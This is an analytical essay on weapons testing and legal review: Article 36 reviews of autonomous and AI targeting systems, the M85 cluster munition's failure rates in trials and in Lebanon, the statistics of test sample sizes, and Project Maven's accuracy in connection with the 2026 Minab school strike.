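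Buchan illustrates how the results might be used with the example of an uncrewed vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects targets by pre-programmed criteria. Tests show that it distinguishes accurately between combatants and civilians at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed on unstable ground in bad weather. He would have the reviewer approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist, so that they deploy it only where its use would comply with the duty of distinction.

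Buchan gives no figures, so the ones here are invented to show what the reviewer would have to decide. Suppose testers run three trials, and in each the vehicle encounters 600 volunteers playing civilians. The last column gives the highest error rate consistent with the result at 95 per cent confidence.

| Trial conditions | Civilians wrongly fired on | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
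| Slow, level ground, clear weather | 0 of 600 | 0.5% |
| Slow, level ground, heavy rain | 12 of 600 | 3% |
| Fast, rough ground, heavy rain | 48 of 600 | 10% |

Comparing the first two rows suggests that rain alone causes errors. The third trial changed both speed and ground, so nobody can tell which caused the additional errors. Two speeds, two kinds of ground and two kinds of weather make eight combinations, and the trials covered three. The reviewer has no direct evidence about fast runs over level ground in clear weather and should not approve them by guessing.

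Even the perfect score has limits. If the true error rate were 0.5 per cent, a vehicle that passed 1,000 civilians in a market town would fire on about five of them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 encounters without an error. On the existing evidence, a reviewer might set these conditions:

- Commanders may use the vehicle only on level ground, in clear weather and at or below the speed tested.
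- They may not send it where they expect it to meet more than a few civilians.
- An operator must be able to disarm it remotely, and must do so if rain begins.

A checklist works only if a tired officer reads and obeys it. Buchan quotes the legal scholar Marco Sassòli on an alternative, "construction changes that make certain uses impossible". For instance, the manufacturer could design the gun to lock whenever the vehicle exceeds its approved speed. A rain lock would depend on the rain sensor, which would need its own tests. Locks also make a weapon less useful, so an army that has paid for an all-weather vehicle may press the reviewer not to require them.

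The reviewer would need details of the trial as well as its error rates, because volunteers in bright jackets are easier to recognise as civilians than farmers who carry long tools. A trial should also include soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. The file should identify the exact software version, describe how the testers chose the scenarios and record every error, including any that the manufacturer blames on a faulty trial. Somebody must decide what error rate is acceptable, because Article 36 sets no figure. Copeland's functional review includes a step for identifying the required standard of compliance, but he doesn't say what that standard should be.

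### Opaque software, poor data and deception

Engineers often cannot explain why a neural network, the kind of software behind most modern image recognition, gives a particular answer. Buchan worries that a good test record without a technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". A good result in a large trial is unlikely to be due to chance, but the software may have learned to rely on the wrong feature. If all the soldiers in a trial stood among trees and all the civilians on a road, the software could score perfectly by recognising trees. An explanation of how it worked would expose this, and so would a second trial in which the two groups swapped places. A reviewer who cannot get an explanation should therefore ask for more varied tests and approve fewer uses that the tests did not cover.

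A weapon's software may be trained on incomplete, biased or synthetic (computer-generated) data, and can then behave unpredictably in places unlike those in the data. A reviewer can compare the sources of the data with the places where the army expects to fight. If the testers use the same synthetic data generator as the developers, any mistake about what civilians look like will appear in both the training and test data, and the software will seem accurate.

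An enemy can also cause errors deliberately. Buchan describes an attacker who alters a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military transport, and another who hacks a weapon and reprograms it to attack civilians. Reviewers should consider such tricks even though the review is limited to normal or expected use. That limit excludes misuse of the weapon, but an army that uses its weapon exactly as intended should still expect the enemy to try to fool it. Testers should include attempts at deception, but they cannot anticipate every trick, so a good result shows only that the weapon withstood the ones they tried.

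Buchan says technical experts must satisfy reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, he suggests limiting the weapon to defence, to stable and predictable surroundings, or to use under direct human control. If no such limit is possible or adequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon. Limiting a system to defence is less protective than it sounds, since the Patriot systems that killed three aircrew in 2003 were defensive weapons.

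### Software that advises

Buchan classifies Lavender as a means of warfare because it helps the army choose targets and so directly affects its offensive capability. On this view, a party to the Protocol that adopted similar software would have to review it. It is not obvious that Article 36 covers Lavender, because the software does not fire anything. Buchan contrasts it with Iron Dome, the Israeli air defence system, which he considers a single weapon system because every step from identifying a rocket to engaging it is automatic, whereas people make decisions between Lavender's output and the bomb.

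The American approach could lead to a different answer. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, and a 1979 US Army regulation limits the term "weapon system" to the weapon and the components that have "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Software that produces a list of names would probably fall outside that definition, even if officers approved nearly every name on the list.

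Buchan's broader test needs a limit, because armies use maps, radios and spreadsheets to plan attacks. He would exclude software that only maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate, and include systems that process information for targeting. Some products will do both mapping or navigation and targeting. But the test has the advantage of depending on what the software does, so the Israeli army could not avoid a review by describing Lavender as a database.

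A review of such software might also have to question its purpose. Where's Daddy?, another Israeli system, tracks targets to their homes, so its normal use puts families and neighbours at risk. Buchan says reviewers must warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike. They should also tell commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition. Commanders already have most of these duties, so repeating them may change little. A condition specific to the software could do more, such as requiring officers to reconfirm the target's location shortly before a strike. That might have prevented the bombing in Gaza that killed two women after the target had left.

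### When a change calls for a new review

Some AI systems continue to learn in service, so their behaviour can change after reviewers have approved them. In Buchan's view, an existing weapon becomes "new" again, and needs another review, only if it changes materially. A state must therefore repeat the review if programmers modify software that defends its own networks to pursue intruders into the attackers' networks, but not if engineers make a drone lighter to save fuel. Buchan rejects the view that states must review AI weapons continuously.

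Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from their inception through their years in service. Copeland describes three stages, in which lawyers first advise the designers, then determine whether the weapon is lawful before anyone uses it in war, and afterwards monitor whether it remains lawful. He wrote in March 2024 that Australia planned to try out the functional review over the following 12 to 24 months.

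Buchan's position fits the word "new" in the treaty and spares reviewers from reopening a file after every trivial update, which is a practical advantage when so few states review weapons at all. But small changes can add up. If each of ten updates raises a weapon's rate of wrong engagements by 10%, none may look material, but together they multiply the rate by about 2.6. Systems that learn in the field pose a further difficulty, because they change without anyone submitting an update for approval.

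The two approaches are closer than they first appear. An internal Australian Department of Defence rule already required legal review of "materially modified" weapons before they entered service. Monitoring would also show an army that a learning system had changed materially. The British Ministry of Defence sets a lower threshold for further review than Buchan, requiring it after "any change" in a system's use or capability. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) uses cyber weapons, which also evolve, as a guide to what should trigger a review of AI that learns.

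An army could meet most of both sides' concerns by switching off learning in the field and repeating the original trials after each update. It should compare the results with those of the approved version, because comparing them with the previous version would miss a gradual decline. This would be expensive, and the weapon could not adapt as quickly to new enemy tactics. But if a weapon selects human targets, it is hard to see how a reviewer could know what the approval covered without these steps.

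### Whether review is enough

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols on particular weapons. Legal reviews have been one of the easier subjects to agree on, and the convention's expert group included them in the guiding principles it affirmed in 2019. However, the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024) found that states differ widely on how useful the reviews are.

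In 2023 the group agreed by consensus that reviewers must establish whether autonomous weapons "are capable of being used in conformity with" international law. Another article in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* quotes this passage from the group's report. The test is modest if reviewers stop there. Buchan's vehicle would pass because it can be used lawfully on a clear day, even though an army could also send it out in the rain.

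In its June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that users will probably not know whom or what these weapons will strike, or when and where. It calls for new bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and on those that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use. The ICRC cites the ban on blinding lasers as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use becomes widespread.

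If a state had joined such a treaty, its reviewer would have to reject Buchan's vehicle whatever its test results, because the treaty would specifically ban weapons that target people. A shared rule would also reduce the harm from secret or careless reviews, because other governments could recognise a prohibited type of weapon without seeing the review file. They might still struggle to prove that a particular machine could fire without an operator.

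Opponents of a binding treaty rely on existing law. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia contends that the law of war already governs autonomous technologies, while the United States prefers voluntary norms. Opponents have reasonable arguments. Existing law already prohibits weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. A ban on all machines that target people would also prohibit any that turned out to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. "Unpredictable" is also a vague standard, since every weapon sometimes behaves unexpectedly.

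The Red Cross replies that technologically sophisticated wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" instead of the promised precision. This is a fair answer to promotional claims, but it does not separate the effects of autonomy from those of heavy bombing or permissive orders. The low number of known reviews is stronger evidence against relying on existing law. Although the United States has reviewed weapons for longer than most parties to the Protocol, it also weakens its own case by treating reviews as a policy, which it could change without breaking a treaty.

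Supporters of a treaty hoped that the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, would start negotiating one. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states in favour, but JURIST describes the 98 more loosely, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could block an agreement.

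*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the conference, describes how the draft text was cut back. The talks were due to end on Friday 20 November but ran into Saturday morning. Around two o'clock, the draft proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

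Under the final text, the expert group will work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The text gives the group a deadline but also lets Russia or the United States veto a binding protocol when the two years are over.

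## Cluster munition failure rates in tests and in war

Governments had a similar argument in 2007 and 2008 while negotiating a treaty on cluster munitions. Some wanted to ban nearly all of these weapons, while others wanted to exempt models that met a technical standard, such as a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent.

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. A bomblet that fails to explode is a dud. Most weapons leave the people nearby unharmed when they fail, but a dud bomblet can lie in a field or garden for years and kill whoever disturbs it. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes how a woman in the Lebanese village of Aynata died in April 2007 when she disturbed a bomblet buried in her garden, months after the war between Israel and Hezbollah ended. Nobody intended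 her death, so it is a safety failure even in the engineers' sense.

A more reliable bomblet is therefore both a better weapon and a safer one, unless civilians are nearby when it lands. If an army fires at a village, bomblets that always explode will kill more villagers during the attack. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) counts 1,063 people reported killed or injured by cluster munitions worldwide in 2025, 946 of them in attacks and 117 by remnants. Perfect reliability would not have protected the people harmed in attacks. But one year's figures understate the harm from duds, which still kill people in Laos more than 50 years after the bombing there stopped.

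### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

The M85 is an Israeli bomblet that weighs about 300 grams. An artillery shell typically carries 49 of them. Israel Military Industries developed it because American bomblets failed so often, and gave it a self-destruct device meant to set it off if it does not explode on landing. Governments in the treaty talks widely regarded it as the most reliable bomblet of its kind. According to Ynet, the manufacturer claimed that fewer than 1 per cent were duds, and British commanders who used the M85 in Iraq in 2003 assumed a dud rate of 0.74 per cent.

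Later tests gave slightly worse results. In a 2005 trial in Norway, 2.3 per cent of the British bomblets failed, and in a test of Norway's own stock, 2.04 per cent failed. In a much larger trial by the Norwegian army in 2006, 104 of 9,408 bomblets failed, or 1.11 per cent.

King, a former British bomb disposal officer, and his Norwegian colleagues studied how the M85 had performed in southern Lebanon in 2006. Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines and campaigns against cluster munitions, published their study. Israel had not released data on where it fired the M85 or how many it used, so the researchers worked from the debris. They confirmed 19 places where M85s had landed and examined six in detail. At four of these, a specially trained team searched the surface and then used detectors to look for buried duds. The researchers used empty casings and other shell parts to determine how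 many shells, each holding 49 bomblets, had opened over a site. At one site, the team attributed 17 duds to three shells, which had scattered 147 bomblets.

Three sites had enough evidence for a firm figure, and the failure rates there were 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent. Together they had 42 duds from 392 bomblets, or nearly 11 per cent. A failure rate of 1 per cent would have left about four. The researchers left out shells that had hit the ground unopened or opened too low, to measure the bomblets alone. At one site, three such shells had left 43 duds, and including them would have raised that site's rate from 12.2 to 25 per cent.

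Israel's defenders could dispute the study on several grounds. Katz, in *Safer Israeli cluster bombs not used*, reported that Israeli defence officials denied using the company's bomblets in Lebanon, but the researchers photographed the ones they found. Others argued that nobody could calculate a failure rate without Israel's firing records. Counting shells at each site largely overcomes this problem, though the count may be wrong where farmers or soldiers had already removed debris.

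A better objection is that the researchers learned of the sites because somebody had found duds there. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, about six shells in ten would leave no duds and would never enter the sample. This could inflate the average, but it cannot reconcile the findings with the manufacturer's claim. At a true rate of 1 per cent, only about one shell in 100,000 would leave six or more duds, as a single shell did at the third site. Another clearance group estimated a rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent at a different site after a brief search, and expected a full search to find more. The researchers did not try to establish an average for the whole war, and their study is much stronger evidence that 1 per cent was wrong than that 10 per cent was the average.

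### Why the tests were too optimistic

An M85 bomblet must complete a long sequence of steps before it can explode. The spinning shell throws the bomblets out several hundred metres above the ground. A ribbon unfurls from each one and unscrews a pin, and the spin then moves a slide that brings the detonator into position, arming the bomblet. The same movement lights a slow-burning fuse, which should fire the detonator a few seconds after landing if the impact has not. Neither the impact nor the fuse can set off the bomblet if the slide sticks or the detonator is faulty.

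The Norwegian range is a flat field of sand and gravel. Hard ground helps a bomblet explode on impact, while mud, snow and thick vegetation cushion its fall. Weaknesses in the self-destruct device are also harder to detect on hard ground, because the device matters only when the impact fails to set off an armed bomblet. That happened to 35 of the 9,408 bomblets in the trial, and the device failed in nine of those 35, or about a quarter. If soft ground prevented 20 per cent of bomblets from exploding on impact, and the device failed at the same rate, 5 per cent would be duds even if every bomblet had armed.

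The land in Lebanon, however, was mostly hard and stony, so soft ground does not explain the results there. King and colleagues considered other conditions favourable too, since professional soldiers fired well-kept ammunition and came under little fire.

The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were about 16 years old, while those in the Norwegian trial were eight or nine. The researchers thought this difference was unlikely to have had much effect, but the condition of the duds gives some reason to doubt that. Only nine of the 104 Norwegian duds were armed, compared with about half of those from shells that had opened normally in Lebanon. The rate of unarmed duds was therefore about five times as high in Lebanon as in the trial, but the rate of armed duds was about fifty times as high. When a bomblet arms, lands on hard ground and still does not explode, the most likely cause is a faulty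 explosive component, and slow-burning fuses are known to age badly.

The amount of propellant also matters, because a larger charge makes the shell spin faster and puts more stress on the bomblets as they leave it. In the Norwegian trial, 0.92 per cent of the bomblets failed with the smaller charge and 1.47 per cent with the larger. Israel has longer-barrelled guns that can fire a still larger charge, although it is unclear which charge its crews used in Lebanon. King and colleagues say the angle at which the shell falls should make no difference.

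Some of the gap comes from how people count duds. The manufacturer also advertised a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06 per cent, which leaves out unarmed duds. If 5,000 bomblets produce 350 duds, of which 35 are armed, the failure rate is 7 per cent but the "hazardous" rate is 0.7 per cent. To test whether unarmed duds were harmless, Norwegian researchers put them in cement mixers to simulate rough handling and transport. They expected no explosions, but 32 of the 133 duds blew up, including 18 of the 93 M85s. The "hazardous" rate therefore excludes duds that are dangerous to pick up.

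### What a test can prove

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt about the true failure rate, because a few bad bomblets may have escaped the sample. If each bomblet fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n of them all work is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need a sample so large that a rate of p would produce a perfect result no more than 5 per cent of the time:

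(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 per cent, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.01005, or 298.1, so the testers need 299 bomblets without a dud. For a rate of one in 10,000, it gives the roughly 30,000 error-free encounters that Buchan's armed vehicle would need. Dividing three by the failure rate gives approximately the same results.

Each dud increases the number of bomblets needed to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, from 473 with one dud to 773 with three. A sample of 10,000 can contain up to 83 duds and still show a rate below 1 per cent. The Norwegian trial had 104 duds in a slightly smaller sample. This result is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.3 per cent, so the trial did not establish whether the rate was above or below 1 per cent.

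The formula also assumes that bomblets fail independently. Seven shells hold more than 299 M85s, but the 49 bomblets in a shell have the same spin and opening height, and probably came from the same production batch. Seven shells are therefore much weaker evidence than 299 independent trials.

Above all, the 95 per cent confidence applies only to the conditions of the test. A thousand successes on gravel do not establish how often bomblets fail in mud, just as image recognition software can lose accuracy outside its test conditions. Testers can vary the conditions, but each combination needs its own sample, and someone has to clear the duds afterwards. In 1999 Norwegian testers planted spruce trees on their range and found that the trees had no effect on the failure rate. In Lebanon, many bomblets got caught in olive trees, which have very different foliage.

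### From a percentage to a number of duds

Even a failure rate of 1 per cent can leave many unexploded bomblets, because armies fire them in very large numbers. According to Human Rights Watch, a typical volley of six American M26 rockets contains 3,864 bomblets. The British army fired 102,802 M85 bomblets in Iraq. The mine clearance centre in southern Lebanon, drawing on Israeli media reports, estimated that about four million bomblets of all types had landed there.

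| Use | Bomblets fired | Duds at 1% | Duds at 5% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One volley of six M26 rockets | 3,864 | 39 | 193 |
| British M85s in Iraq, 2003 | 102,802 | 1,028 | 5,140 |
| All types in Lebanon, 2006 | 4,000,000 | 40,000 | 200,000 |

The true number in Lebanon was probably much higher. Most of the bomblets were older American types, and the clearance centre thought an overall failure rate of 25 per cent was realistic, which would mean a million duds.

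### One per cent in American policy

The 1 per cent limit was in use elsewhere before the Pentagon made it a condition for using cluster munitions. Norway told other governments in 2004 that it applied such a limit whatever the climate or terrain. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Landmine Action, who edited the M85 study, suspected that producers and users had chosen 1 per cent because it was the lowest rate they could reasonably achieve in tests. If he is right, the limit was not based on how many duds a farming village could tolerate.

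In June 2008 US Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy that, from 2019, would have barred American forces from using cluster munitions with a failure rate above 1 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reversing Course, DoD Will Retain Cluster Munitions* quotes a description of this requirement as "unwaiverable". On 30 November 2017 Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. The new one lets commanders use less reliable munitions "in extreme situations to meet immediate warfighting demands" (Congressional Research Service, *Cluster Munitions*, 2022) and sets no deadline for the armed forces to replace them.

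In Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions*, a Pentagon spokesman defended the change by saying that giving up the existing stocks would have created "a critical capability gap" and risked "much greater military and civilian casualties in a conflict". That could be true if the alternative were a longer war or heavier bombardment, but the Pentagon had already had nine years to find replacements.

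The 2017 policy appears to remain in force, and the United States has since moved further from a ban. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the United Nations' annual resolution in support of the cluster munition treaty. Only Russia also voted against it, while 138 states voted in favour. Three months earlier, Israel had signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States. In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a plan to send Ukraine almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Turkey.

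### A standard or a ban

Armies have their own reasons to want a reliability standard. A dud does the enemy no harm, and it may later kill soldiers who advance over the same ground. A standard also gives manufacturers a target, and the M85 shows that improvement is possible. If all four million bomblets in Lebanon had failed at the M85's rate of about 10 per cent instead of 25 per cent, there would have been 600,000 fewer duds. For an army that will use cluster munitions regardless of the treaty, this is a strong argument for replacing the old ones.

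Passing a failure-rate test is a weak reason to exempt a weapon from a ban. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which accompanied a new edition of the M85 study, rejects the claim that any submunition can fail only 1 per cent of the time in combat. It adds that even 1 per cent would be too high because so many submunitions are used. If 500 missiles with single warheads fail 10 per cent of the time, they leave 50 duds. If each missile instead carries 950 bomblets that fail at the same rate, they leave 47,500. A child can also pick up a bomblet much more easily than a large warhead buried in the ground.

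A numerical limit would also be hard to enforce, because most governments and manufacturers keep their test data secret. It might encourage riskier use. Human Rights Watch found that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care with the M85. A limit on duds also would not protect people nearby when the bomblets explode as intended.

Norwegian People's Aid recommends alternatives such as guided shells with a single warhead and sensor-fuzed weapons, which carry a few larger submunitions that seek individual targets. King and colleagues acknowledge that firing enough sensor-fuzed weapons to prove their failure rate statistically would be prohibitively expensive. The case for these weapons is that they release fewer submunitions and so leave fewer duds, even if nobody can prove that each submunition is more reliable.

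The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in May 2008, does not include a permitted failure rate. It bans the M85 despite that weapon's self-destruct device. By September 2026 the convention had 112 parties, according to Mines Action Canada (2026), and another 12 states had signed but not ratified it. No party is confirmed to have used cluster munitions since joining. But the United States, Russia, Ukraine and Israel have not joined, and in March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave.

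Lithuania argued that newer safety and self-destruct mechanisms "minimize humanitarian concerns". Norwegian People's Aid replied that no cluster munition on the market or in development meaningfully changes the findings of the M85 study. Showing otherwise would require evidence from combat or much more realistic trials. The remaining parties met in Laos in September 2026, and CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that the convention has a new five-year action plan.

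## Project Maven's image recognition and the Minab school strike

Image recognition software can lose accuracy when an army takes it from test images into a war, just as the M85 failed far more often in Lebanon than on a Norwegian gravel range. The best-known military use of such software is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus (2026) calls it arguably the American military's most significant AI project. Maven began as a pilot that classified objects in drone footage, according to a Carnegie Endowment interview with Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project. The current version, the Maven Smart System, is made by Palantir, a data analytics company. It combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, labels possible targets and suggests weapons. People approve the strikes,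 so it is a decision-support system.

On 28 February 2026 American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, and critics quickly blamed AI. The accounts published so far attribute the strike mainly to an out-of-date intelligence record. Maven's published accuracy had been poor, but none of these accounts describes software that misread an image.

### How an image model earns its score

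The simplest test measures a model's accuracy, which is the share of pictures it labels correctly. Two models with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. Suppose 100 pictures show missile launchers and 100 show buses. One model recognises only 20 of the launchers but labels every bus correctly. Another recognises all 100 launchers but labels 80 of the buses as launchers. Each is right about 120 of the 200 pictures, or 60 per cent. An army would miss most of the enemy's launchers if it relied on the first model and would bomb many buses if it relied on the second.

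Finding objects in a large image is harder than labelling a picture of one object. The model draws a box around each object, names it and gives a confidence score. Testers compare this box with one drawn by a person. They divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and commonly count the detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5. Precision is the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. If an army acts only on high-confidence detections, precision usually rises and recall falls. Many benchmarks combine precision and recall across all confidence thresholds into a single number, from which a buyer can learn little about performance at the threshold the army will use.

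### Why scores from everyday photographs do not carry over

ImageNet, the benchmark that did most to popularise modern image recognition, consists of photographs from the web, usually taken from near eye level in decent light, with the subject large and close to the centre. A satellite photographs a tank from above, at any angle of rotation. If each pixel covers half a metre, a tank seven metres long and three and a half wide fills 14 pixels by 7. If a model places its box three pixels off lengthways and two sideways, the overlap is only 0.39 and the detection counts as wrong. In a close-up where the tank fills 400 pixels by 200, the same error gives an overlap of 0.97. Worse, 98 pixels may not contain enough detail for anyone to tell a launcher from a fuel lorry.

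Infrared cameras, which armies use at night, record heat instead of colour. A tank with a cold engine can look quite different from the same tank after an hour's driving, and around dawn and dusk a vehicle may be so close in temperature to the ground that it almost disappears. Training a model on colour photographs does not expose it to these changes in appearance.

Benchmarks also contain a much higher proportion of targets than most landscapes do, so a model's precision, the share of the tiles it marks that really contain a target, is usually lower in a real search. Suppose a model finds 90 per cent of launchers and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the image tiles without one. Its precision is 99 per cent on a benchmark where half the tiles show a launcher, but below 2 per cent in a search where only one tile in 5,000 shows one.

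Unlike people in holiday photographs, an enemy tries to fool the camera. Hiding real launchers under nets causes false negatives, and building dummy ones causes false positives. A strike on a dummy wastes a missile and may kill civilians if the dummy is near a house. Enemies also learn which camouflage works. Suppose a model detects 90 per cent of vehicles under each of four camouflage patterns and 20 per cent under a fifth. It averages 76 per cent in a test that uses all five equally, but detection falls to 20 per cent once the enemy paints every vehicle with the fifth pattern. A fixed benchmark cannot measure that change, so testers need people who play the enemy and are free to exploit any weakness they find.

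### Maven, an Air Force model and Ukrainian drones

Maven's accuracy was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures are for software from 2024 or earlier. Image recognition has improved quickly since, so they do not show how well Maven performs now. An army that relies on Maven in 2026 needs results from the version it is using.

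The old figures still illustrate how little an overall score reveals. A score of 60 per cent doesn't show whether Maven mostly missed real targets or mostly marked things that were not targets. The score also depends on the mix of test images. A system that is right 75 per cent of the time in clear weather and 30 per cent in bad weather will score 60 per cent when a third of the images show bad weather. In a winter campaign with bad weather two days out of three, it would score 45 per cent.

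An experimental US Air Force model was overconfident as well as inaccurate. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said that it was about 25 per cent accurate in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. Engineers call a model well calibrated if, for example, about nine in ten of its detections made with 90 per cent confidence are correct. An inaccurate model can still be fairly safe to use if its confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, because the operator then knows when to look again.

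The Patriot's firing rule needs an accurate probability, so poor calibration undermines it. With the threshold of 0.8 from the earlier example, a crew that trusted the 90 per cent figure would fire. If the true probability were 0.25, firing would do twelve times as much expected harm as holding fire.

Simpson blamed the training data and said the failure was "not the algorithm's fault". Distinguishing the data from the algorithm helps an engineer repair the model, but it doesn't protect the people who could be bombed. Training data are part of the product, and a test that used images from the same source as the training data would have missed the fault.

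Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one manufacturer's estimate, but he has a commercial reason to give a higher one. His operators order every strike themselves, to protect civilians, and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said theirs do too. Matviyuk still wants to reduce the operator's role, and he thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against targets that aren't hidden.

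### Better than which human?

Supporters of military AI often argue that a machine only has to be better than the person it replaces. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has made the best-known case. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it hold fire where a soldier would shoot before checking the target. It does not grieve for a dead friend or take revenge. It can combine readings from many sensors faster than a person can, and it can record what the soldiers around it do. Arkin also cites surveys in which American troops in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians. He claims only that future machines, not existing ones, might follow the laws of war better than people do in some limited situations. If he is right, refusing to use such machines would lead to more deaths.

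On the 2024 figures, Maven clearly failed this test. The analysts made 16 mistakes in every 100 identifications, and the software made 40. One old result does not refute Arkin, who was writing about what machines could become. But it shows that a machine can do worse than people, so a manufacturer has to show that its system does better, with evidence from the conditions in which the army will fight.

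The record of human conduct in war gives Arkin's argument some support. Lawfare cites an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015 that killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified them. But these were failures of whole organisations, including their analysts, commanders and procedures, so replacing one frightened soldier would not have prevented them.

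The result also depends on which human the software is compared with. Much of Arkin's case rests on fear and anger, which affect a soldier at a checkpoint much more than an analyst at a desk, and Maven does an analyst's work. It could be compared with an analyst who has a day to study one building, or with an exhausted one who has hundreds to approve before morning, so an army can make its software look better by overworking its staff. It could also fairly be compared with an analyst who uses the software as a second opinion. If the two together make fewer mistakes than either alone, the software's outperforming an unaided analyst is no reason to remove the analyst.

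A machine that makes fewer mistakes per target can still do more harm in total, as Ben Daniel argued about AI in Gaza. If analysts prepare 100 targets and get 84 right, they make 16 mistakes. If a machine prepares 1,000 targets and gets 95 per cent right, it makes 50.

Mistakes by people are also easier to catch, because different people tend to make different mistakes. If three analysts work independently and each is right 84 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time. Using three copies of a model with the same accuracy brings no improvement, because they all make the same mistakes. In practice, analysts share training and sources, so voting improves their accuracy by less than this, but it still helps.

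Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have far fewer fatal accidents than human drivers even though each one attracts great attention. The comparison is reasonable but limited, partly because military systems face opponents who try to deceive them. Regulators can also count crashes and miles driven, whereas armies often fail to count the civilians they kill, so neither the machine nor the human it replaces has a reliable accident rate. Albergotti adds that automation increases the number of strikes an army can carry out and could in the worst case "make deadly errors at scale".

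### The strike on Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school was on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons on the first morning of the American and Israeli air campaign. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, describes three strikes on the compound. After the first, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them, and the second strike hit that room. In a later reconstruction, Associated Press (2026) reported only "at least one" American missile.

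The death toll varies by source. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* reports that Iranian authorities told the New York Times at least 175 people had died, while Reuters (2026) quoted Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva as saying the strike killed 150 students. In the United States, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 civilians, and two dozen senators wrote of approximately 175 dead, 120 of them children. Some of these figures cover only students, and several come from a government at war. Human Rights Watch reviewed lists with dozens of names and matched some of them to details on body bags and coffins, which confirms individual deaths but does not establish a total.

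The school building had once been part of the naval base. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the two, the watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The yard had markings for a sports pitch, and the walls had blue and pink decorations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The school also had its own website. Yet the American military's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still listed the building as part of the base. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* reports that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the agency's information to create the target coordinates.

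### Missed warnings

According to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder, one analyst had noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Officials later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one.

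The New York Times found that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The playground had been visible for two years by then. If these reports are right, the old images already showed evidence that the building was a school, and newer ones would have helped only if someone had asked what the building was.

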